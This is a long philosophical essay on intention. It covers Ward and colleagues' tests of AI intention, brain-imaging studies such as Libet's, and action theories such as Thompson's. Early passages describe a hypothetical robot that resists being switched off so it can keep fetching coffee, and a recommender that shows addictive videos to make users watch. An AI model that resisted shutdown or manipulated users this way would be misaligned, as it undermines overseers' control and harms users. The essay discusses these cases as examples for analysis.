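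If people who like drama were guaranteed to watch whatever the program shows, comedy would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. That is more than 0.9, so the program would no longer have a reason to prefer addictive videos to comedy. It therefore showed addictive videos with the intention of making drama lovers watch. Comparing addictive videos with always showing drama shows that it also intended to make comedy lovers watch. Suppose that addictive videos also keep users up late, which neither helps nor harms the program. If comedy were guaranteed to keep them up late too, it would still be worth only 0.5, so the program does not intend the lost sleep. Guaranteeing both outcomes would make comedy worth 1, but guaranteeing the watching is enough, so the lost sleep doesn't belong in the smallest set.

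The result depends on which alternatives we compare. In the original example there is no fee, and the program can learn each user's taste. Matching videos to tastes scores exactly as well as showing addictive ones, so we cannot tell why the program chose addictive videos by comparing those two policies.

The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee may resist being switched off because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. If it were guaranteed to stay on, it wouldn't need to resist, so by this definition it resists with the intention of staying on. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if the agent's decision can affect the outcome and the outcome can affect the agent's payoff.

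The calculation for the video program used the program's own payoffs and beliefs. Beliefs matter in cases like this one: Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Because an observer may not know an agent's payoffs and beliefs, Ward and colleagues added a behavioural definition, by which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed, again with no unnecessary outcomes included. They proved that the two definitions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy under every possible change to its environment, given a further condition about ties.

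The behavioural definition was applied to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not enough to explain its behaviour. Another agent had trained with the coin in many places. It changed its route when the coin moved, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

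Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but not when the user mentioned an apple. In another test, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Both changes fit the definition well.

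A third test shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped translating once the user's knowledge was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, which would make its case like Louis's. Alternatively, the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. This is a serious difficulty with language models, because the usual way to tell them that an outcome is guaranteed is to add text, which can also change what they believe or care about.

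An advantage of this method is that the observer doesn't have to find the intention inside the system. The method also works whether the intention is a momentary state or spread over time, because the formal definition covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a policy for a whole task. But the observer needs to know what the agent would have done if circumstances had been different, and a record of what it did doesn't show that. This is easier to find out about software than about people. Nobody can return Ana to Wednesday and guarantee her arrival in Boston, but an engineer can restore an agent's context and run it again with one line changed, as researchers have since done with real incidents.

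An overseer would check different evidence under each of the three approaches at step 117, when the agent moving the database is handling a date error.

| Definition | What settles whether the agent intends the outcome | What an overseer would check at step 117 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Levesque: a persistent goal | The later course of events, together with the agent's present goals and beliefs | Whether the agent keeps the goal in the remaining steps until it believes that the new server is running or never will be |
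| Rao and Georgeff: a basic attitude held at each time | The stored state, if the program has a separate store of intentions | Whether moving the database is in that store, and whether the program acts on what the store contains |
| Ward and colleagues: the reason for a choice | Choices under changed conditions | Whether the agent stops working on the date error when it learns that the database is certain to reach the new server anyway |

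## Searching for intentions in the brain (1983–2021)

Rao and Georgeff could look up what their programs intended because they had built the part of memory that held it. Nobody has a comparable map of the human brain, so neuroscientists have asked people to form very simple intentions, such as to bend a finger or add two numbers, and looked for brain activity that accompanies them.

### Libet's clock

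Before people move of their own accord, the voltage at the scalp changes slowly. Researchers call this change the readiness potential. It is so faint that they have to average recordings of many movements to see it. It comes largely from the supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps prepare movements.

The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of intending to move before or after this change begins. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked participants to bend a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, 40 times in a series. Participants watched a spot circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and, after each movement, reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. When they had not planned the movement, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before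 it, but they reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain starts a voluntary action about a third of a second before the person is aware of wanting to act.

But the participants had intended to move for much longer than that. *The performance of mind* (2026) points out that they had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. A participant who agrees at ten o'clock to bend her finger 40 times has a future-directed intention from then until she finishes, even while she is only watching the clock. Libet's method dated the urges she acted on. According to a passage that Kalis quotes in *No Intentions in the Brain*, participants could call the experience an urge, a decision or an intention, and usually chose "wanting" or "urge".

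It is also unclear whether the readiness potential is a sign of any decision. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and two colleagues proposed a model in which a level of activity, x, drifts up and down until it reaches a threshold and sets off a movement. In each short time step Δt, the level changes by:

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

Here, I is a steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, k is the rate at which activity leaks away, ξ is a random number, and c sets the size of the fluctuations. The push alone would bring activity to about I/k, a little below the threshold. A random fluctuation then carries it across the threshold.

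If we line up many such movements by the moment of crossing and average the activity before it, we get a slow rise that looks like the readiness potential. Similarly, if a river floods a bridge several times a year, the average water level over the days before each flood will rise smoothly. But the start of a rise does not make a flood inevitable, because on other occasions the water rises nearly as high and then falls.

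Schurger and Uithol (2015), in *Nowhere and Everywhere*, suggest that people commit to moving only about 150 milliseconds before they move, which is close to when Libet's participants said they decided to. They cite an experiment in which Schurger's team sometimes interrupted participants with a signal to move at once. The quickest responses followed a slow build-up that had begun before the signal, although nobody could have been preparing to respond to a signal they didn't expect. However, another group has found that random variation in brain activity decreases before self-initiated movements but not before movements in response to a signal, which suggests that some real preparation takes place. Still, the model shows that averaging over many movements can make a state appear to start at a definite time, even if no such state started then in any of them.

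### Adding or subtracting

Experiments in which people decide now and act later come closer to Ana's case. In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain* (2007), Haynes, Sakai and colleagues told eight people to choose silently between adding and subtracting whenever the word "select" appeared. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared. Two seconds later, a screen showed four possible answers, one correct for addition and one for subtraction. The answer a participant picked revealed which operation she had chosen. The answers were in random positions, so she could not have spent the delay preparing to move a particular finger.

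Throughout, a functional MRI scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, which follow changes in the activity of neurons. Haynes and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the patterns of brain activity that came before addition from those that came before subtraction. They trained it on seven of each person's eight blocks of trials, tested it on the remaining block, and repeated this until they had tested every block. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, the classifier was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The total activity there was the same for both operations, so the information must have been in the fine pattern.

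This is good evidence that something in people's brains during the delay depended on what they intended to do. But for each block of 32 trials, Haynes and colleagues combined the delays before additions into one pattern and the delays before subtractions into another. Each pattern therefore summarised about 16 delays of several seconds each, rather than a single intention at a single moment. The classifier also had to distinguish only two intentions, and had been trained on examples of both from the same person. Haynes told Live Science, in *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions* (2007), that the method could not become a general mind-reading device, because researchers first have to observe people having the kinds of thoughts they want to detect.

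Once the numbers appeared, the classifier no longer did better than chance in that region, but it now succeeded in a region further back, where it had failed during the delay. Haynes proposed that an intention for the future has to be copied to a different region before the person can carry it out. This resembles Searle's view that a prior intention gives rise to a separate intention in action. But Brozzo could say that a single intention has moved, just as a letter remains the same letter when someone moves it from a desk to her pocket. The experiment can't show which description is right, especially since the numbers and the answers appeared so close together that Haynes and colleagues could not separate intending from preparing to press a button during this period.

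### A prediction seven seconds ahead

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) used similar classifiers to look for the beginnings of a choice. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half-second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They took 21.6 seconds on average to press, which left plenty of time to search for earlier signs. In 88.6% of cases, they placed their decision in the last second before the press.

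Seven seconds before a participant reported deciding which button to press, activity patterns at the very front of the brain predicted her choice. Because blood oxygen responds slowly to neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimated that the activity itself came up to ten seconds before the reported decision. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013) puts the accuracy of these early predictions at 55 to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

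Soon and colleagues suggested that the decision might already have been made in the frontal region and then stored in a region further back until the person became aware of it. But a slight leaning towards one button would produce the same result. If we know that Ana slept badly, we can predict better than chance whether she will order coffee or tea, even though she has not yet decided. Schurger and Uithol likewise suggest that the classifier may detect background activity that biases a choice without being the intention. They add that we should expect such activity, because otherwise decisions would come from nowhere.

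Scanners measure brain activity imprecisely, so a score of 60% could come from a firm intention detected poorly or a slight leaning detected well. Haynes's classifier was wrong 29% of the time even though his participants had certainly made up their minds during the delay. To tell a firm intention from a leaning, researchers would need to know what the person would have done if something had changed, for example if she had been offered a small reward for pressing the other button.

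### The case against discrete intentions

Uithol, Burnston and Haselager (2014), in *Why we may not find intentions in the brain*, thought that neuroscientists were looking for the wrong kind of thing. Studies had placed the intention to move a finger just in front of the supplementary motor area, the intention to add or subtract in the prefrontal cortex, and the intention to speak in areas including Broca's area. The reported times ranged from a third of a second to ten seconds before awareness. If the researchers were all looking for the same kind of state, it is puzzling that they found it in such different places and at such different times.

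Uithol and colleagues argued that the search for intentions in the brain assumed that intentions are independent of context and discrete. If they are independent of context, Ana's intention to fly to Boston has the same content in her office on Monday as at her front door on Friday. A discrete intention has a clear boundary between what it is about and what it is not about, remains identifiable while it interacts with other states, and has its own effect on what the person does.

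They found a clear version of this picture in Elisabeth Pacherie's three-level model, which many neuroscientists had adopted. The top level is a distal intention, which is for planning. On Monday Ana can reason about flying to Boston without knowing which taxi will come. When the taxi arrives on Friday, she fits the plan to her surroundings by forming a proximal intention to pick up the suitcase by the door. A motor intention then specifies how wide to open her fingers and how hard to pull. It works too quickly for reasoning, and norms like consistency do not apply to it. Each level normally sets off the one below, and only the lower levels deal with details of the situation.

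If the brain works this way, the best place to look for distal intentions is towards the front of the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. This region helps people plan over longer periods and return to a task after an interruption. But activity there depends heavily on context. Joaquín Fuster and colleagues trained monkeys to press one colour or another on a screen depending on which tone they had heard, and recorded from more than 300 neurons. Many were active between the tone and the colours, when a monkey might have had something like an intention to press red. But their activity kept changing during the task, and some were active only at certain stages.

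Imaging studies of people gave similar results. In one, the areas nearer the front were more active when participants had to combine verbal and spatial information than when the two came separately. Uithol and colleagues argued that we would not expect this if these areas stored plans without details. In another study, participants had to remember to switch tasks after a certain time. While they waited, one prefrontal area carried information about which task to do next and another about when to switch. Just before the switch, the two areas exchanged roles.

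Uithol and colleagues concluded that intentional action results from many processes that continually affect one another and respond to the surroundings, with no discrete intention controlling them. A person either presses a button or doesn't, but that is no evidence against their conclusion. A tossed coin also lands heads or tails, although it moves continuously through the air and no part of it determines the outcome.

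### One intention, many patterns

The argument from conflicting places and times is weak. An intention to speak and an intention to add might well involve different brain regions, just as remembering a face and remembering a tune do. Libet's and Soon's results also don't conflict about when intentions occur, since Libet timed an urge and Soon may have found a leaning.

Results agree better when researchers compare similar tasks. *Functional localization and categorization of intentional decisions in humans* (2021) pooled 35 experiments that compared free choices with instructed ones. Free choices consistently involved more activity in certain parts of the frontal and parietal lobes and in the anterior insula, a region deeper in the brain. But we can learn little about intention from this comparison, because a participant who follows an instruction to press the left button also intends to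 press it. Subtracting one kind of trial from the other therefore removes much of what the two intentions have in common, and the remaining activity probably reflects choosing.

The argument from changing activity is better, but a functionalist has a good answer to it. If an intention is whatever state plays a certain role, its physical form can change over time. Suppose a restaurant owner writes Ana's reservation in a notebook, later copies it to a computer, and finally puts a card on a table. It is the same reservation throughout, because at every stage it keeps a table free for her. Similarly, an intention may survive a complete change in which neurons are firing.

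Schurger and Uithol come close to accepting this. They argue that the pattern of activity for an intention must vary from one occasion to the next "even when, functionally speaking, the intention remains the same". But when they imagine searching perfect recordings of the brain for an intention, they require the very same neural event to be present whenever we attribute the same intention. A functionalist has no reason to accept that requirement.

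Bratman's planning theory also fits these findings better than Uithol and colleagues allow. Ana fills in her plan as the week goes on, so we should expect some of the corresponding brain activity to change and to respond to her circumstances.

But before calling the activity we find an intention, a functionalist has to say what the different patterns have in common and show that this shared feature affects what the person does. Uithol and colleagues ask for such a test, in which researchers vary the context and check whether the supposed intention still has its own effect. Haynes's experiment had hardly any context to vary, since the numbers appeared only after the delay. A more demanding experiment would train the classifier on people about to add prices and test it on people about to add scores in a game. Researchers would then change the activity and see whether the people subtracted instead.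 Such changes are much easier to make to the activations that researchers probe in language models.

### How much of the role does any region play?

Many researchers had proposed that activity in and just in front of the supplementary motor area is the intention to act now. In *Weighing in on decisions in the brain*, Waller (2021) compared this activity with a list of what intentions are supposed to do. According to Waller, an intention should settle the person on one option, represent the plan, and be connected with the person's own agency. It should also help start, guide, and sustain the action.

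The candidate area fits the role of settling on an option fairly well. Someone who has decided to do one thing has to hold back from doing others, and damage to this area can make that difficult. One patient with damage on both sides would pick up and use nearby objects even when there was no reason to. Damage to the area also makes it harder for people to carry out sequences of movements, which is evidence that it represents plans. But it is unclear how specific these representations are, because the readiness potential also appears before people do mental arithmetic.

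The connection with the person's own agency is more doubtful. Electrical stimulation of the area can produce an urge to move, which supports the connection. But hypnotised people who squeezed a ball without being aware of any intention to do so had much the same readiness potential as people who squeezed it in the ordinary way. Someone who accepts unconscious intentions could say the hypnotised people did intend to squeeze the ball, but then we could not use people's reports to check whether the activity was an intention.

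The area may help to start actions, since damage to it can leave people with little initiative. In severe cases they don't begin to speak or eat. But activity there was not enough to make monkeys act, and some patients have acted intentionally without a readiness potential. The evidence that the area guides and sustains movements is weaker still. Waller found better candidates for this role in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to the muscles, and to a lesser degree in the neighbouring premotor cortex.

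Waller took this to support the view that an intention is spread over several regions and over time while someone is acting. This reading is plausible, but the evidence would also fit Uithol and colleagues' view that there are many processes and no intention. Evidence would favour Waller's reading if it showed that the regions work together to do what a single intention should, such as correcting a movement when something gets in the way. Even then, it would concern intentions to act now, not the intention Ana has on Tuesday while she works on her budget.

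### Charles and the party

Kalis accepts much of Uithol and colleagues' evidence but thinks they drew the wrong conclusion about intentions. In *No Intentions in the Brain*, Kalis argues that the idea of intentions as discrete, context-free states comes from academic philosophy and psychology. In everyday life, people also use talk of intentions to blame, promise and tell others what to expect of them. When Charles says he intends to go to a party next week, he commits himself, and his friends can complain if he makes other plans.

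On Kalis's account, Charles intends to go to the party if enough of a certain pattern is present: he buys a gift, keeps the evening free, looks forward to the party and gives suitable answers when people ask about it. No single element is essential, and his saying that he intends to go does not make it true. He might make another appointment because he looked at the wrong date, and still intend to go. If he keeps saying that he will go but prepares nothing and constantly forgets about it, there may be no fact about whether he intends to.

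Kalis thinks that intentions are not things or states at all, so the pattern is not itself the intention. On this view, having an intention is more like having a quick temper than having a car. If so, we should not expect neuroscientists to find intentions in the brain, and their failure so far is as unsurprising as failing to find a friendship in one friend's head. But the failure would also be unsurprising if each intention were a real state spread over many brain regions, so it does not favour Kalis's account over a functionalist one.

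If an intention is a pattern that takes time, it also seems that an intention can't be very brief, and Kalis accepts this. It is not obvious how brief is too brief. Haynes's participants formed an intention to add and carried it out within about fifteen seconds. Suppose Ana had decided to fly to Boston, and a minute later her sister had phoned to call off the visit. It would be natural to say that for a minute Ana had intended to go, though she had not prepared anything or turned down a lunch invitation.

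Kalis could reply that the pattern includes how Ana came to her decision and what she would have done if nobody had phoned. This seems the best reply, but it removes much of the difference between a pattern and a disposition, and a neuroscientist could in principle study the basis of a disposition. Kalis also says that an intention cannot cause anything if it is not a state. We must then explain Ana's packing by saying that Ana herself, and not a state of hers, caused it. Kalis admits that causation by agents is just as controversial as causation by mental states.

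### Remembering to do something later

Ana has to keep her intention for four days, and she is busy with other things for most of that time. Prospective memory is psychologists' term for remembering to carry out an intention later. In a typical experiment, participants do a main task, such as judging whether words belong to certain categories, and must also press a special key if a particular target appears. Researchers want to know what keeps the intention available while participants concentrate on the main task.

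The psychologist Rebekah Smith argued that people must reserve some attention to watch for the target. This constant monitoring should slow their work on the main task, and in 2003 she reported that it did. Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel held that people sometimes monitor, but at other times the target brings the intention to mind by itself, as a postbox can remind someone of the letter in her bag. They call this spontaneous retrieval.

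In experiments that Einstein, McDaniel and colleagues published in 2005, participants slowed down if they had to look out for the syllable "tor", presumably because judging the meaning of a word does not require attention to its syllables. If the target was the whole word "tortoise", they usually remembered to press the key with little or no slowing. In another experiment, participants set the intention aside while they did a different task. They still responded more slowly to the target words than to similar words, which suggests that the targets brought the intention to mind even when participants had no reason to watch for them.

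Brain imaging supports the distinction. In 2013 McDaniel and colleagues reported that targets like the syllable were accompanied by sustained activity towards the front of the prefrontal cortex, while targets like the whole word produced only brief activity when they appeared. This doesn't rule out monitoring between appearances of whole-word targets, since people may monitor too slightly for it to slow them measurably or show up in a scanner. But it is hard to believe that Ana monitors constantly, since she would have to keep it up while doing her accounts and through hours of dreamless sleep.

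### Memories that fall silent

Even keeping something in mind for a few seconds may not require continuous brain activity. Neuroscientists long assumed that neurons hold such a memory by continuing to fire. In 2008 Gianluigi Mongillo and two colleagues proposed that a burst of firing could instead temporarily strengthen the connections between neurons. These connections would hold the memory, and later activity passing through them could bring it back.

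Nathan Rose and colleagues tested an idea of this kind in 2016. They asked participants to remember two items and told them which one they would need first. A classifier could soon detect only that item, and did no better than chance with the other. A magnetic pulse to the brain briefly made the other item detectable again, but only if the participant might still need it. In 2017 Michael Wolff and colleagues got a similar result by flashing an irrelevant image while people remembered the angle of a striped pattern. The brain's response to the flash contained information about the angle, much as a sonar echo does about the seabed.

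The memories may not have been silent before the pulse or the flash. In 2021 Joao Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed Wolff's recordings and argued that the memories had been active all along, and that the flash may only have reduced the random variation hiding them. So when a classifier fails to find a memory that we know a person has, there are at least two possible explanations. The memory may be silent, or it may be active but hidden by random variation.

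These experiments tested memory for images and words over a few seconds, not plans that last a week. The evidence that activity can stop is better for longer periods. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient so deeply that electrodes on the scalp detect no brain activity for many minutes, yet patients generally still have their old memories when they recover. If a patient had decided a month earlier to sell her house, we would expect her to wake up still intending to sell it, without having to decide again.

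The physical structure of her brain, including the connections between neurons, most likely preserved her decision. This supports the view that a standing intention can be present without any activity of its own, but it does not show that the structure is sufficient for an intention. Kalis could say that the structure only helps the pattern to continue. Either way, a recording of her brain activity during the operation would show no sign of the plan, no matter how precise it was. To detect the plan from activity alone, someone would have to make her brain respond to something, as Ana's husband would by waking her with a question.

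## Intention as action already under way (from 2008)

Most philosophers who disagree about where Ana's intention is on Tuesday assume that she has not yet begun to fly to Boston. Michael Thompson rejected this assumption in *Life and Action* (2008), holding that someone who intends to do something is already in progress towards doing it, however little they have done. On this view, Ana's trip has been under way since Monday, and when her husband says that she intends to fly, he is describing the progress of the trip rather than a state that will later cause it. Anscombe had seen no sharp line between doing something and going to do it. Richard Moran and Martin Stone read her as holding a view like Thompson's, though a review of *Essays on Anscombe's Intention* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Thompson did not argue in his book that the view was hers.

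### Being in the middle of something

Thompson relied on a contrast that linguists call aspect. "Ana walked to the office" presents the walk as complete. "Ana was walking to the office" presents it as incomplete, and it can be true even if a car hit her as she stepped off the first kerb. Speaks (2009) explains in *Thompson on aspect and the primacy of naive action explanations* that Thompson used this contrast to distinguish events from states. Being taller than six feet is a state, so there is no such pair of sentences about it.

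An action can be in progress while nothing is happening. For example, "He is organizing the peasants" can be true of a revolutionary who is taking a nap. We also use the progressive before an action starts, as when Ana's husband says on Monday that she is flying to Boston on Friday. Thompson thought that "going to" works similarly. It can be true that Ana was going to fly even if she never flew. This helps with the case of Nora, who lost all interest in Boston when a roof tile hit her. Cohen and Levesque's definition implied that she had never had a persistent goal, but Thompson can say that on Tuesday she was on her way to flying and that the tile ended this on Thursday.

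This way of talking is weak evidence on its own, because we use it for any scheduled event. "The museum is opening at ten tomorrow" does not mean that the opening is already under way. But Thompson did not need every such sentence to describe something in progress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention describes a subtler view, on which the progress may be so slight or interrupted that it would be odd to say "She is doing it".

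Thompson's view differs from a dispositional account because a disposition has no finishing point, though neither view requires anything to be happening in Ana at three in the morning. A glass is no nearer to completing its fragility on Thursday than on Monday, whereas Ana is nearer to having flown. McDowell, who thinks that intentions persist, likewise describes an intention in action as changing shape, with more of what the person intends behind her and less ahead. A dispositional account explains Ana's packing as the sort of thing she tends to do that week, while Thompson's explains it as part of something larger that she is doing. Ana's momentary copy could have all her dispositions, but it is hard to see how it could be in the middle of a trip that it never began.

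### Two arguments from ordinary speech

Thompson's first argument is that we intend *to do* things. Ana believes that Boston is cold, but nobody "believes to go" there. If an intention were an attitude to a proposition, as a belief is, we should be able to report Ana's intention with "that", but the obvious attempts fail. "Ana intends that she flies to Boston" sounds like a policy of flying there regularly. "Ana intends that she is flying to Boston" suggests that she wouldn't mind if the plane turned back halfway, and "Ana intends that she will have flown to Boston" suggests that she wouldn't mind being carried aboard asleep. Thompson can easily explain these failures, because if intending is being on the way to doing something, what one intends must be something one can do.

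There are exceptions, such as Speaks's example of intending to be taller than Michael Jordan. People who think intentions are mental states can also explain the pattern. If an intention is a state that guides what it is about, it has to be about something a person can guide, such as a journey. Or they can look for a better that-clause, such as "Ana intends that she will get to Boston by flying there". Ferrero's *Can I Only Intend My Own Actions?* sets out the contrast that any such account has to explain. People can desire almost anything but seem able to intend only what they do themselves.

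The argument also proves too much, because we say "want to" just as naturally about wants that nobody acts on. One week, Davidson wanted to go to London but did not intend to go and was not on his way there. Thompson extended his account to wants that explain what someone is doing, but we use "to" with both kinds of want, so it cannot by itself show that anything is in progress.

His second argument concerns how we explain actions. A cook can say he is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, or because he intends to make one. Thompson called the first explanation naive and the second sophisticated, and thought the naive kind was more basic. A naive explanation explains an action by a larger action it is part of. The two kinds also mix freely, since the cook may intend to buy butter because he is making an omelette. And if he is breaking eggs because he is making an omelette, it seems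 to follow that he is breaking them because he intends to make one. We would expect this if making an omelette and intending to make one are both ways of being partway to a finished omelette.

Hurley (2009), in a review of *Life and Action*, admired this theory but worried that it only postpones the question of why an action makes sense. Breaking eggs makes sense if making an omelette does, but then we have to ask why making an omelette makes sense. That is true, but the same question arises if we explain breaking the eggs by an intention.

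Bianchin (2015), in *Intentions and Intentionality*, raises a more serious problem. A tree leans because it is falling, and a missile turns left because it is going to hit a target. These explanations have the same form as Thompson's, but trees don't intend anything. Bianchin argues that a woman walking to school differs from the tree because she represents getting there as her goal, and that representing a goal requires a mental state.

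Schwenkler, in *Naïve Rationalization* (2024), draws on Anscombe to distinguish Ana from the tree in a different way. A trainer can inform a woman that she is sweating because she is exercising so hard, but nobody could usefully inform Ana that she is packing because she is flying to Boston, since she must already know this if it is her reason. That knowledge is presumably in her mind, so Thompson would have to say that it is part of the action in progress rather than a separate state that directs it.

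Thompson also imagined people who had no words for wanting or intending and explained every action by another action. They might first learn to say "because I am going to plant tomatoes", and later add words like "intends" for actions that might never be completed. Schwenkler finds the last step puzzling. Suppose the airline has cancelled Ana's flight and only her husband has heard. He can no longer say that she is packing because she is flying on Friday, but he can say that she is packing because she intends to. If she isn't going to fly, how can "intends" describe the progress of that action?

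Schwenkler suggests comparing this with acting on a belief that isn't knowledge. A man may take an umbrella because it is raining or, if it isn't, because he thinks it is. The comparison is helpful, but it makes intention look more like belief, and Thompson wanted to keep the two separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly argues that a single account of how "because she is flying" and "because Boston is cold" explain Ana's packing has to relate her intention to her belief about the weather, and that this is easier if both are mental states.

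### Tadpoles and long journeys

Devlin Russell's *Intention as Action under Development* (2018) describes an intention as an immature action, much as a tadpole is an immature frog. On this version, Ana's intention on Monday is her flight to Boston at a stage when it does not yet look much like flying.

Ferrero (2017), in *Intending, acting, and doing*, instead places intending and acting on a continuum, all along which people actively and intelligently guide what they do towards their goals. Where we draw the line between intending and doing depends on context. An airline might say that Ana's trip begins at the gate, while her sister might say it began when she bought the ticket. Ferrero thinks the distinction looks sharp only because we model it on extreme cases.

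Ferrero's account fits Thursday, when Ana is packing, better than it fits the middle of the night, when she isn't guiding anything. A defender can say that actions have gaps, as Steward allowed for the cook who answers the phone. But the cook is still making a cake only if he keeps his purpose, so his intention seems to explain why the action is still in progress, whereas Thompson needed the action to explain the intention.

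The defender could reply that the cook's keeping his purpose and his still being engaged in making a cake are the same fact. This is consistent, but something must still distinguish this cook from one who has just given up. The obvious candidate is what each is disposed to do when he puts down the phone, or whatever state underlies those dispositions.

### Three hard cases

Suppose Ana intends to blink at three tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't need to prepare, so it is hard to say what is already under way. Thompson could reply that progress can be very slight, and Russell could reply that an immature action may not yet involve any steps.

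Levy gives a harder example in *Disjunctivism about Intending*. An academic intends to go on sabbatical abroad in three years. He knows that colleagues have done it, but has no idea what arrangements they made and has put off finding out. His intention is little more than an entry in a mental diary. Will Small had developed Thompson's view by suggesting that someone who intends a future action must at least know how she could do it, and Levy's academic doesn't know this.

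We can still say that the sabbatical is under way, but this seems to mean only that he intends to take it, in which case we have not explained intention in terms of anything else. The comparison with tadpoles doesn't help much, because a biologist can find and examine a tadpole's body before she knows what the tadpole will become.

Russell's comparison is more useful when someone has prepared to act but not begun. A man who buys flour and eggs for next week's cake is not yet baking, and criminal law often treats preparing a crime differently from attempting it. Russell can accept this, because immature and mature things often deserve different treatment.

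In another case, a man intends to walk home by the shortest route, which is 900 metres long. Without noticing, he takes a wrong turn and walks 50 metres. Even if he turned back now, he would walk 1,000 metres in total, so he can no longer do what he intends. If he is not on his way to walking home by the shortest route, Thompson's view is false. If he is, he is on his way to doing something impossible, and it is hard to explain how his steps are directed at that result without mentioning his intention.

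Russell has a good reply to the first part of this problem. A tadpole with a fatal defect is still an immature frog, although it can never become an adult. Likewise, a walk might be the early stage of something it can't become. But a tadpole belongs to its species because of its parents, whereas this walk is an attempt at the shortest route, it seems, because of what the man decided when he set out and still has in mind. If he noticed the street sign, he would be annoyed and turn round. Thompson could count the man's decision as the first part of the walk, but something has to preserve that decision while the man goes the wrong way.

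Finally, suppose that Ana intends to have either wine with dinner or dessert, but not both. Because she may choose either one, she isn't on her way to drinking wine or to eating dessert. A plan can easily include "or" and "not", but it is less clear how an action in progress could.

Sometimes both options serve the same end. If Ana intends to take the bus or a taxi, she is on her way to getting to the airport. If she intends to have wine or dessert but not both, we might say she is on her way to having a modest dinner, though this sounds contrived if she has no such aim. Russell's biological comparison suggests another reply. A female honeybee larva becomes a queen or a worker depending on what the other bees feed it, so something can be developing before it is settled which of two things it will become. This explains the "or", but biology prevents the larva from becoming both, whereas Ana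 has to keep herself from having both by refusing dessert after she has drunk her wine.

Ferrero's idea of guidance is more promising, since Ana can guide her evening within a limit without heading towards one particular action. The idea would also fit her intention not to be hit by a car on the way home. But she has to keep track of the limit somehow, and whatever she uses to do so will look a lot like one of Bratman's plans.

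### Levy on success and failure

Levy also explains intending in terms of acting, but doesn't think that everyone who intends to do something has begun doing it. He first argues that Bratman's plans don't fit every intentional action. When a ball suddenly flies past a woman, she may catch it intentionally without a plan. If she misses, she probably won't try another method. Bratman suggested that she might be acting on a general policy of protecting herself, but Levy points out that the first time someone catches a ball, she doesn't yet have such a policy.

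Levy's own account resembles a view about perception called disjunctivism. Someone who sees a cup and someone who hallucinates one may be unable to tell their experiences apart, but disjunctivists deny that they have the same kind of experience. Levy similarly holds that a woman who gathers wood with the intention of making a fire is either making one intentionally, which explains why she is gathering the wood, or botching it, perhaps because the wood is damp. He denies that she is in the same state of intention in both cases. He also thinks we should understand failure through success, just as we explain what a clock is by describing one that works.

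A natural objection is that success and failure can feel the same. Suppose a blindfolded woman tries to raise her arm without knowing that it has just become paralysed. She seems to have the same intention as someone whose arm goes up. Levy replies that what intentions do matters, not how they feel. A woman who fails to light a fire usually tries again, looks for drier wood or gives up, while one who succeeds may put the kettle on. The only reason the paralysed woman doesn't react to her failure is that she can't detect it.

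Someone who believes in a common state can answer that this state includes many dispositions, such as looking for drier wood if the fire won't light and putting the kettle on if it does, and that circumstances determine which of them show. Levy responds that success can explain some things better than intention alone. Suppose a chief executive is interviewing candidates because she is expanding her business. If she only intended to expand it and her strategy had stalled, she might have been slower to hire, so the interviews would have been less likely.

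Levy is right about the interviews, but success and failure could still have a state in common. "The glass is breaking" explains a sudden noise better than "The glass is brittle", but the glass is brittle before it breaks and while it is breaking. Until the woman with damp wood discovers the problem, she may do exactly what a successful fire-maker does, and the simplest explanation is that the same state is guiding them both.

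Levy accepts that future-directed intentions can be states. On his account, Ana's state on Tuesday is one that, if it lasts until the time comes, will lead her either to fly intentionally or to botch it, and it ends when she starts to act. But in the taxi on Friday, most of Ana's journey is still to come, and she seems to need her original intention in order to keep going, just as Brozzo argued for the Channel swimmer.

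### A hundred evenings

Even if intentions are inner states, we may need to look at a long period to judge how well someone is carrying one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action says that extended actions, which take more than an instant, challenge causal theories like Davidson's. Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) develops a theory of rationality that starts from such actions.

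Tenenbaum pointed out that many of our projects are vague. Writing a good book takes many evenings, but no exact number. An author can therefore go out tonight without giving up on her book, and she may have a good reason to go. But if she does this every night, she will never write the book. Tenenbaum concluded that someone can act irrationally over a period without acting irrationally at any moment during it.

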